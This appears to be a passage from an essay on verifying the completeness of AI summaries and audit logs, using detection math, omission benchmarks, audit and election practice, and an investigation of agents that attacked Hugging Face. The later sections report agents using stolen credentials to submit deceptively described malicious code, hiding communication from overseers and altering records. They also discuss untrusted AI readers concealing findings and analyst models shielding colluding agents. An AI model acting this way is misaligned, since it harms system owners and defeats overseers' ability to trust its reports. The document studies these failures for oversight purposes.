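A complete proof shows that the model gave these labels, not that the labels are correct. If the model wrongly labels the salesperson's view "proper", the summariser can prove that no view was labelled "improper", and the claim passes every check. A model that misses 10% of improper views will miss the same ones with or without a proof.

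The proof is still useful because it separates dishonesty from poor judgement. The summariser can't hide a view that the model flagged, so the company can concentrate on testing how well the model judges. The company can also have the model score each view instead of answering yes or no, and have the officer read the 3,000 highest-scoring views. A proof of the scores and a certificate that the list omits none of those views prevent the summariser from influencing which ones the officer sees. Whether the officer finds the improper view then depends only on whether the model scores it among the top 3,000.

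Fixing the model in advance, though, lets a salesperson who has the weights try different times of day and stated reasons for a view until the model classifies it as proper. As with any other rule, choosing the model after the log is final makes this harder, but if one model misclassifies a view, the next may too.

### Where no cheap check is known

Suppose a log of 2 million views contains one improper view. No known method can guarantee finding it with much less judging than reading every entry would take, unless someone signed verdicts at the time, a program can reliably recognise improper views, or an honest rival AI points to the right entry. The METR investigators faced a similar problem with their 18.8 million other entries, because deciding whether an entry is intentional communication takes judgement.

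This conclusion assumes that a person has to judge each entry separately, and that the verdict on one entry guarantees nothing about the others. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the polynomial methods because their oracles have a structure that connects all the answers. Human judgement of log entries might have a looser structure, since people apply similar reasons to similar cases. But the officer would need a guarantee that the rare improper view fits this structure too, and nobody has yet found a way to provide one.

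## Errors made while reading the entries

Suppose the summariser certifies a list of all 212 exports and the officer reads every entry. The unapproved export is on the list, but the officer mistakes it for the quarterly backup. The false summary then passes even though the certificate is valid.

### The chance of recognising a critical entry

Let d be the probability that a reader who opens a critical entry recognises it as critical. If one of n entries is critical and the officer reads k at random, the chance of opening it is k/n, so the chance of catching the omission is d·k/n. If d is 70%, the officer has a 0.021% chance of catching the unapproved export by reading 3,000 entries, compared with 0.03% if d were 100%.

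Reading errors matter more when the officer reads every relevant entry. Then k/n is 1 and the chance of a catch is d, so the officer misses the export 30% of the time even after reading the full log. Digests, certificates and codes can't lower that rate, because they only affect which entries the officer sees. Reading errors matter much less for claims that, if false, many entries would contradict. If a fraction f of the entries are critical, a 95% chance of a catch takes about 3/(d·f) reads instead of 3/f, or 4,300 instead of 3,000 when f is 0.1%.

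A second reader helps if the two readers' misses are independent, because the probability that both miss the export is then (1 − d)², or 9%. AI models' misses are often not independent.

| What the readers do | Total reads | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| One reads all 212 exports | 212 | 70% |
| Two each read all 212 exports | 424 | 91% |
| One reads 3,000 random entries from the whole log | 3,000 | 0.021% |
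| Two read the same 1,500 random entries | 3,000 | 0.014% |
| Two read 1,500 different random entries each | 3,000 | 0.021% |

The first reading of an entry adds d/n to the chance of catching a critical entry, while a second reading adds only d(1 − d)/n. A second reader should therefore open new entries if they are as likely to be critical as the ones already read. Double reading makes sense for a short list that the first reader has finished.

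Readers also mistake harmless entries for critical ones. If the officer does this with one harmless entry in 1,000, 3,000 reads produce about three false alarms, and an officer who rejects the summary at the first alarm will reject 95% of true summaries. Requiring a second reader to agree lowers that share to 0.3%, but also lowers the chance of recognising a real critical entry from 70% to 49%. With only about three alarms, the officer can instead investigate each one, for example by phoning the manager who is supposed to have approved the export.

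### How well language models notice missing text

Language models are very good at finding one odd sentence in a long document. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also notice what is missing. Each model received both an original text and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model lists with the share of its listed lines that are missing, so a model can't do well by copying out the whole text.

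The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The same models scored 56.9% lower on average when looking for omissions. In a test that varied how much was missing, models tended to do worse when fewer lines were gone, which suggests that a single omission would be especially hard to find.

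Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model links each part of a text to other relevant parts, because a gap contains nothing to link to. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a visible marker wherever a line was missing. A checker can't do this, because it would need to know already where the omissions are.

Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code, it scored 23.4% with a general prompt and 44.7% with one written for the task. It found at least 92% of the missing lines with either prompt, but an average pull request had about four missing lines, and the model listed 26 with the general prompt and 13 with the specific one. The first full run had failures on long prompts. After the researchers split the work into chunks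 and checked that no rows were missing, the overall results improved from 71% to 96% and from 59% to 92%. Claude 4 Sonnet is now far from the strongest model available, so these figures are a lower limit on what current AI can do.

An ordinary file-comparison program would find nearly all of these missing lines. A summary is harder to check because it rewords its source and deliberately omits most of it. The reader has to decide which of the omitted details should have been included.

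Chen and colleagues tested this kind of search on lists of acceptable answers. When two correct answers were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters found 10–15% of the missing answers. When nothing was missing, they suggested about one unnecessary addition per list. A leading model proposed more additions, but on lists whose complete answers were known, its rate of detecting omissions was indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate.

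### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues built a benchmark to find out whether AI judges can detect omissions in clinical notes. They couldn't use existing notes as the standard, because all 98 clinician-written notes they audited differed materially from the transcript of the consultation. They constructed their own test pairs as follows:

1. AI models extract the facts from a transcript, and other models audit the list.
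2. The researchers repair the clinician's note until it contains the listed facts.
3. They remove one fact from a copy of the note, and a panel of models checks the removal.
4. For comparison, they make other copies that add a false statement or alter a true one.

This produced 298 pairs with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. Removing a fact was difficult because notes often state the same fact more than once. The panel rejected 44% of attempts at complete removal, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

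The researchers then tested eight designs for an AI judge that reads the transcript and one version of the note. Their main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed version below the intact one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed the same gap with a judge from a different model family.

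In practice a judge sees one note and has no intact twin for comparison. Among the designs that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact notes, a difference that could be chance. Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy:

| Change to the judge | Effect on omissions |
|---|---|
| Ask about missing information as well as unsupported statements | With yes/no answers, it flagged 40–42% of flawed notes but also 32% of intact ones |
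| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | It flagged fewer notes of both kinds |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | The paired score rose by 0.036 on average |
| Add an instruction to report omissions | The paired score rose from 0.505 to 0.556, with 12% false alarms |
| Let an optimiser rewrite the prompt | On unseen notes, one prompt scored 0.023 lower than before and another 0.004 higher |

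Giving the judge more room to reason raised one design's score from 0.570 to 0.670. It also improved detection of added and altered content, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close.

### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the researchers asked about particular facts instead of asking "is anything missing?" In their pipeline, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another audits the list and grades how serious it would be to omit each fact. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline raises an alarm if any critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

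A judge given a single prompt to list the facts and then check them, with enough room to do so, caught 36.9% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. This cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it gave only a score, while the pipeline identified the missing fact.

Most of the benefit came from asking the judge for a separate verdict on each fact. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score from 0.570 to 0.634, while asking for separate verdicts raised it to 0.786. Averaging those verdicts lost much of this benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. In a held-out test, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, compared with 7.6% for the average at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

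One objection is that the pipeline does well because it lists facts from the transcript, which is also how the researchers built the test. They answer that a cruder recipe with its own prompts reached a similar paired score. A physician who reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge also sided with the pipeline every time, though this physician was one of the authors.

Even at these rates, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a note is complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The pipeline raises 49 alarms, about half of them correct, and 7.9% of the notes it passes still have an omission, compared with 10% before the check. The single prompt raises 93 alarms, 37 of them correct, and 7% of the notes it passes have an omission. Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such omissions,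 the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four.

Other methods also start from the source. *OmitEHR* uses clinicians' own summaries to learn which sentences in a patient's record tend to matter, then lists important sentences that the AI's summary doesn't cover. Clinicians confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary from this method, compared with 3.3 from a pipeline that used a language model throughout. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source and measure whether the summary becomes less likely under the model. Their method distinguished covered facts from omitted ones with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. It did much worse when they reworded the source, and it requires someone to choose which fact to test.

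For the access log, the equivalent is a second AI that labels every entry. It only has to recognise an unapproved export when it reads one, not notice that the summary left one out. Its d for that task, meaning how well it can tell unapproved exports from other entries, still limits the result.

### People looking for rare things

A human reader's d depends on how often critical entries appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and co-workers, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and later studies found it in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in baggage and tumours in mammograms.

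*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%.

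Real screening often involves rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. One unapproved export among 212 is about as rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. An officer who has just passed 200 harmless exports is in a similar position, although reading a log differs from searching an image. The tendency to miss rare targets is another reason to give the officer a short list of suspicious entries, since a higher share of critical entries may make each one easier to recognise.

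*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that forced people to wait before answering, or showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Neither removed the effect, and results for using two readers are mixed. In one study, the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether the target was there. It came back when people in another study were then asked whether the item they chose was the target. The officer could use the first study's method by choosing the ten most suspicious exports and contacting the manager behind each one, so that the final decision doesn't depend on a quick second look.

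People don't seem to miss omissions more often than other errors, as the AI judges do. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. Fox and colleagues did not test people on the notes from their own study, and other published detection rates for people go up to 92%, depending on the task and whether the reader has the source. If d were as low as 30%, the officer would overlook the unapproved export more than two-thirds of the time, even with the complete list of exports.

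### Planted test entries

The company can estimate d with planted fake exports, like those it might use to test a rival AI. If the reader finds 35 of 50, the estimate of d is 70%. For a share p found out of m planted entries, the *Wilson interval*, a standard 95% confidence interval, runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96.

Here the confidence interval runs from 56% to 81%. With 140 found out of 200, it narrows to between 63% and 76%. By the rule of three, even a reader that finds all 50 could still have a miss rate of up to 6%.

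Suppose the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the 212 exports is unapproved. If d is 70% and the reader reports no unapproved exports, that chance falls to 3.2%. It falls to 4.7% if d is 56%, the low end of the interval, and to 2.1% if d is 81%, the high end.

With two readers, the company should count how many planted entries both miss. If each misses 15 of the 50 independently, both will miss about four or five of the same entries. If both miss the same 12, the second reader is adding little.

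Airports already use planted targets. Becker and colleagues describe *Threat Image Projection*, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

Planting entries can also change the d the company is trying to measure. Adding 50 fakes to 212 exports makes nearly one entry in five critical, and readers find common targets more easily, so the result will be too optimistic for days without fakes. Planting one entry a week avoids most of this problem, but takes almost a year to produce 50 results.

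Alternatively, the company can keep planting many entries and benefit from the higher detection rate. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the trials. Adding 50 test trials that each contained a T and gave feedback helped the students find more of the real Ts, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every test trial contained the same letter, detection of the other letter didn't improve. Planting large exports may therefore not help a reader spot a theft split into six smaller ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

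The estimate of d will be too high if the fakes are easier to recognise than the real entries. Suppose a reader recognises 90% of the planted exports, which are large and happen at night, but only 20% of thefts disguised as routine work. After the reader found 450 of 500 fakes, the company would calculate an interval for d of 87% to 92%. Planting more fakes would narrow the interval without correcting it. If d is actually 20%, a reading that finds no theft lowers a 10% suspicion only to 8.2%.

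Fox and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their own work. Their best ordinary judge scored 0.939 on errors they had constructed and 0.827 on errors from a physician-labelled collection, although the second task also lacked a transcript. Results from constructed notes also poorly predicted how often their two better methods, a pipeline and a single prompt, would detect omissions or raise false alarms on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline detected 51.7% of the notes with a known omission and the single prompt detected 85.1%, but their false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%.

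The company can make its fakes more realistic by copying past incidents or by asking somebody who knows the business to disguise them. An untrusted AI reader can report every entry it recognises as fake and stay silent about the real export. If it has the log's digest, it can recognise fakes added after the digest was computed, because they lack a valid membership proof. The company should therefore plant the fakes in a separate copy of the log and give the reader that copy's digest.

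## Logs that are themselves incomplete

Suppose a fault stopped the database from logging the unapproved export. The log then contains 211 exports, all approved. "No unapproved exports" is an accurate summary of the log, even though one took place. The digest matches, the completeness certificate is valid, and every stored piece is available. An honest rival AI that reads all 10 million entries finds nothing wrong.

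Let c be the probability that a critical event leaves an entry in the log. If the officer reads k of n entries and recognises a critical one with probability d, the chance of catching the event is c·d·k/n. Digests, certificates and better readers don't raise c, because they all work from the existing log.

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody made an unapproved export, then reads every entry without error and finds none. If the log captures 93% of such exports, the chance falls to 0.8%. If it captures half, the chance falls only to 5.3%. If the salesperson would have switched off logging first, the log would capture none, and the chance stays at 10%. A capture rate measured on ordinary events may therefore be far too high for events that somebody wanted to keep out of the log.

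Logs also lose entries without any attacker. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and set one of them up incorrectly (OpenAI, 2026). Until 19 February 2026, customers' audit logs were missing some events from that service, including the creation and deletion of access keys and the addition and removal of users. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries, so it learned of the gap from a customer. It could rebuild some entries from other data, but not the details of who had made each change.

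### Gaps that show in the log

If the database numbers its entries and the log skips from 7,204,117 to 7,204,119, one entry is missing. A program can check all 10 million numbers quickly. Numbering also helped in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents had split their files into numbered pieces, sometimes labelled with the total. By checking these numbers and trying to decode the files, Wijk and colleagues classified 1,366 of 5,855 files as incomplete or corrupted.

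Sequence numbers don't reveal an event that never received a number, for example because a faulty service didn't pass it on. They also don't reveal entries cut from the end of the log, unless the officer knows what the last number should be. Anyone who controls the log can also hide a deletion by renumbering the remaining entries.

A hash chain makes such a deletion easier to detect, because removing one entry changes all the later hashes. The log's keeper can recalculate them, but the new hashes won't match a digest that somebody else received earlier. The auditors in Crosby and Wallach's system therefore ask the keeper to prove that the current log still contains everything an earlier digest covered. Every digest needs some chance of being checked this way, because a keeper who knows that nobody will compare a particular digest with later ones can roll the log back and continue with different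 events.

If the company lodges a digest every hour, somebody can delete a new entry before the next digest covers it. The system also relies on the computers that create events to report them, so it can't detect that an event is missing if none of them reported it.

A *heartbeat* is an entry that a system writes at fixed intervals, such as once a minute, even when nothing else happens. If the heartbeats stop, the system or its connection to the log has probably failed. But a general heartbeat might well have continued throughout the fault at OpenAI, since only some types of event were missing. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in the number of events of each type.

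Such an alert works faster when the events are more common. If a company averages 20 exports a day and they occur independently, the chance of a day without any is about one in 500 million, so one empty day is strong evidence of a fault. With an average of one export a week, 37% of weeks have none, and it takes three empty weeks in a row to bring the chance down to 5%. The alert won't reveal one missing export out of 212, because the total would normally vary by about 15 in either direction.

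The company can also make harmless test exports at random times and check that each one appears in the log. If 300 tests all appear, the rule of three puts the loss rate for such exports below 1%. The tests would quickly expose a fault like OpenAI's, but not a salesperson who disables logging for a single export.

### Starting from the source documents

Financial auditors look for missing items by starting outside the accounts. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, explains that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, so the auditor must sample from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor picks shipping documents and looks for each one in the sales ledger. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor picks payments made after the date of the accounts and checks whether the accounts already included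 the money owed.

An auditor who starts with the ledger and looks for the shipping documents can find invented sales but not missing ones. An elusion test on the access log has the same limit, because it samples entries that are already in the log.

For the officer, the shipping documents might be the records of files leaving the company's network. The officer takes a file transfer and looks for the export that produced it. If 3,000 random transfers all have a matching export, up to 0.1% of transfers could still lack one. But if both sets of records include a file identifier, a program can check every transfer and find even one that lacks an export. The officer only needs to judge the mismatches the program finds.

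The two records must not depend on the same equipment, because an export can disappear from both if they pass through one faulty service. OpenAI advised affected customers to consider using their own identity and change-management logs as a second source, which would at least have come from other systems.

Two independent records can also be used to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose the access log has 211 exports, the network record has 200, and 199 appear in both. Then 12 appear only in the log and one, the unapproved export, appears only in the network record. If the records miss exports independently, the expected number missing from both is 12 × 1/199, or about 0.06. This estimate is much too low if the same events tend to be missing from both records. For example,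 a salesperson who photographs the screen creates neither an export entry in the log nor a file transfer on the network.

When an auditor can't find the document that supports a selected item, the PCAOB standard requires the auditor to consider whether the conclusion would still hold if the item were wrong. If it wouldn't, the auditor has to look for other evidence. The auditor also has to ask why the document is missing and whether that suggests fraud. One unexplained transfer could change the conclusion that there were "no unapproved exports", so the officer has to follow up each unexplained transfer.

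### Ballot manifests

Election officials count the ballots before they check the votes. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot by hand. To choose the ballots, they need a *ballot manifest*, which lists each container and the number of ballots in it.

The manifest may be wrong. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) gives the example of a draw that selects ballot 17,256, which should be the 142nd ballot in the 89th container, but the container holds only 140. The auditors then treat the missing ballot as if it showed whatever would cast the most doubt on the result, such as a vote for every losing candidate.

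The same rule covers ballots that the manifest may have left out. Suppose it lists 22,371 ballots, and officials know there can't be more than 24,000:

1. The auditors draw random numbers from 1 to 24,000.
2. If a number is 22,371 or lower, they look for that ballot.
3. If they can't find it, or the number is above 22,371, they count it as a worst-case ballot.

About 6.8% of the draws will fall above 22,371. Bañuelos and Stark prove that auditors can keep the risk of accepting a wrong result below the chosen limit by treating only the missing ballots they draw as worst cases, without adding all 1,629 possible missing ballots to the losers' totals. *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting in person at remote locations, uses this rule for paper ballots delayed or lost in the post.

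The method needs an upper limit on the number of ballots, for instance from the signatures of people who voted. Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method could help without one. They also call a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" unless there is strong evidence that the paper records are accurate.

Colorado's election audits put this into practice. Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires each county to keep its manifest independently of the voting system. In counties whose machines can export a record for each ballot card, the number of records must equal the number of cards in the manifest, so dropped records would cause a mismatch. These counties send the state both files and their hashes by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, people at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die 20 times to produce the number that determines which ballots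 the auditors examine. By then, a county can't adjust its files to suit the sample. According to Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), the state has run these audits in every election since 2017 and has never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction.

A company could follow the same order with its log by taking an independent count, lodging a digest with an outsider and only then drawing a sample. The worst-case rule is less useful to the officer than in an election, where the margin can be wide enough to absorb some worst-case ballots, because a single unapproved export would make the claim of "no unapproved exports" false. If a second system counted 10,000,040 events and the log has 10 million entries, any of the 40 missing events could be an unapproved export. The officer can't confirm the claim until somebody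 accounts for all 40.

### Tracing messages to transcripts

The METR and Redwood Research investigation, published in August 2026, had two records of the agents' activity, the 1.2 million entries from their message board and the transcripts of individual agents. Any message an agent posted should also appear in a transcript, so the investigators could use the board to check for missing transcripts, just as an auditor uses shipping documents to check a sales ledger for missing sales.

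Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board and identified 15 about the attack, but they could find the agent that had written the message in only three cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity, so any summary based on them alone would have left out most of that activity.

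OpenAI then searched for every agent in the relevant tests that had interacted with the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This brought the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages from 7–13 July and asked an AI agent to trace each one to its source. They report that it traced 93 messages to the exact action that wrote them. For another six, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. It found no author for the last one.

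They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. In a separate calculation, they estimated that resets of the agents' computing environments had erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

They also built a larger collection of messages by starting from the transcripts, which was much faster. But they note that this method could not have revealed a missing transcript.

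### What a sample of 100 can exclude

The Wilson interval, which the company used to estimate a reader's detection rate, shows how precise these figures are. The last column applies them to the roughly 63,000 non-file messages on the board.

| What the investigators looked for | Found | 95% interval | Messages this could leave untraced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action that wrote the message | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% | 2,200 to 8,700 |
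| The agent that wrote the message | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% | 100 to 3,400 |

The sample rules out a gap as large as the one in the first set of transcripts. It is consistent with the estimate of a bit over 90%, but also with 87%. "Well over 95%" is a reasonable best estimate for the agents, though 99 out of 100 isn't quite enough to establish it. Even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the total, or about 1,900 messages, could have come from agents without transcripts.

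This test would probably not detect a missing transcript from one important agent. About 1,200 agents used the board, so on average each wrote around 50 of these messages. If one average agent's transcript were missing, a sample of 100 messages would have only an 8% chance of including one of its messages. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 3,600. An agent that read the board but never wrote to it would have no chance of appearing in the sample.

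The estimate also depends on the AI agent that did the tracing. If it missed a message that was in the transcripts, coverage would look too low, and a false match would make it look too high. OpenAI's second search found twice as many of the same 15 messages as the first, so failed searches can have a large effect.

The sample came from one message board, but agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of their unsanctioned communication within the software system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. The investigation also focused on a single week in July, while OpenAI traces the agents' first messages to one another in that system to May.

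The agents had altered some of the records. The investigators found only small changes but couldn't rule out others. OpenAI didn't collect the dump of the board until 20 July. If an outsider had received a digest of the board each day, the investigators could have checked whether older entries had later changed.

Hugging Face had its own record of more than 17,000 events, which it also analysed with AI agents (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 actions that it was "able to recover" from 9 to 13 July. That wording suggests that this record may have gaps too. Matching the recovered actions to the transcripts one by one would test coverage of the attack itself, including the actions of agents that never posted on the board. The two accounts agree that the agents lost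 access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July.

### Relying on AI analysts

The investigators also had to read what they had collected. Even at one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues ran AI analysts during their six days on site, using an estimated $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided free.

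Besides the analyst that missed a large amount of data for an early chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also ran 12 classifier sweeps, in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for a particular kind of behaviour. One sweep found 96 cases but missed several that the investigators already knew about. Known cases can be used like planted test entries, so these misses show that the sweep's d was below 100%. They don't give a reliable estimate of d, because the known cases weren't a random sample.

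Some important findings in the transcripts were unclear in the analysis. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it said the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was. More generally, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but the messages were hard to understand out of context. They didn't have time to read much of the analysis from some sweeps.

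Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies in the analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected any. In the online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter argues that using a model involved in the attack would fail catastrophically if such models were scheming together. Others object to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's power to redact the report. The published version states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

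The investigators reply that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The reading time alone supports this. They also believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. A model from another developer might have been less likely to protect the agents, and some commenters asked whether OpenAI had allowed one. Using one would probably have given a competitor's model access to confidential transcripts.
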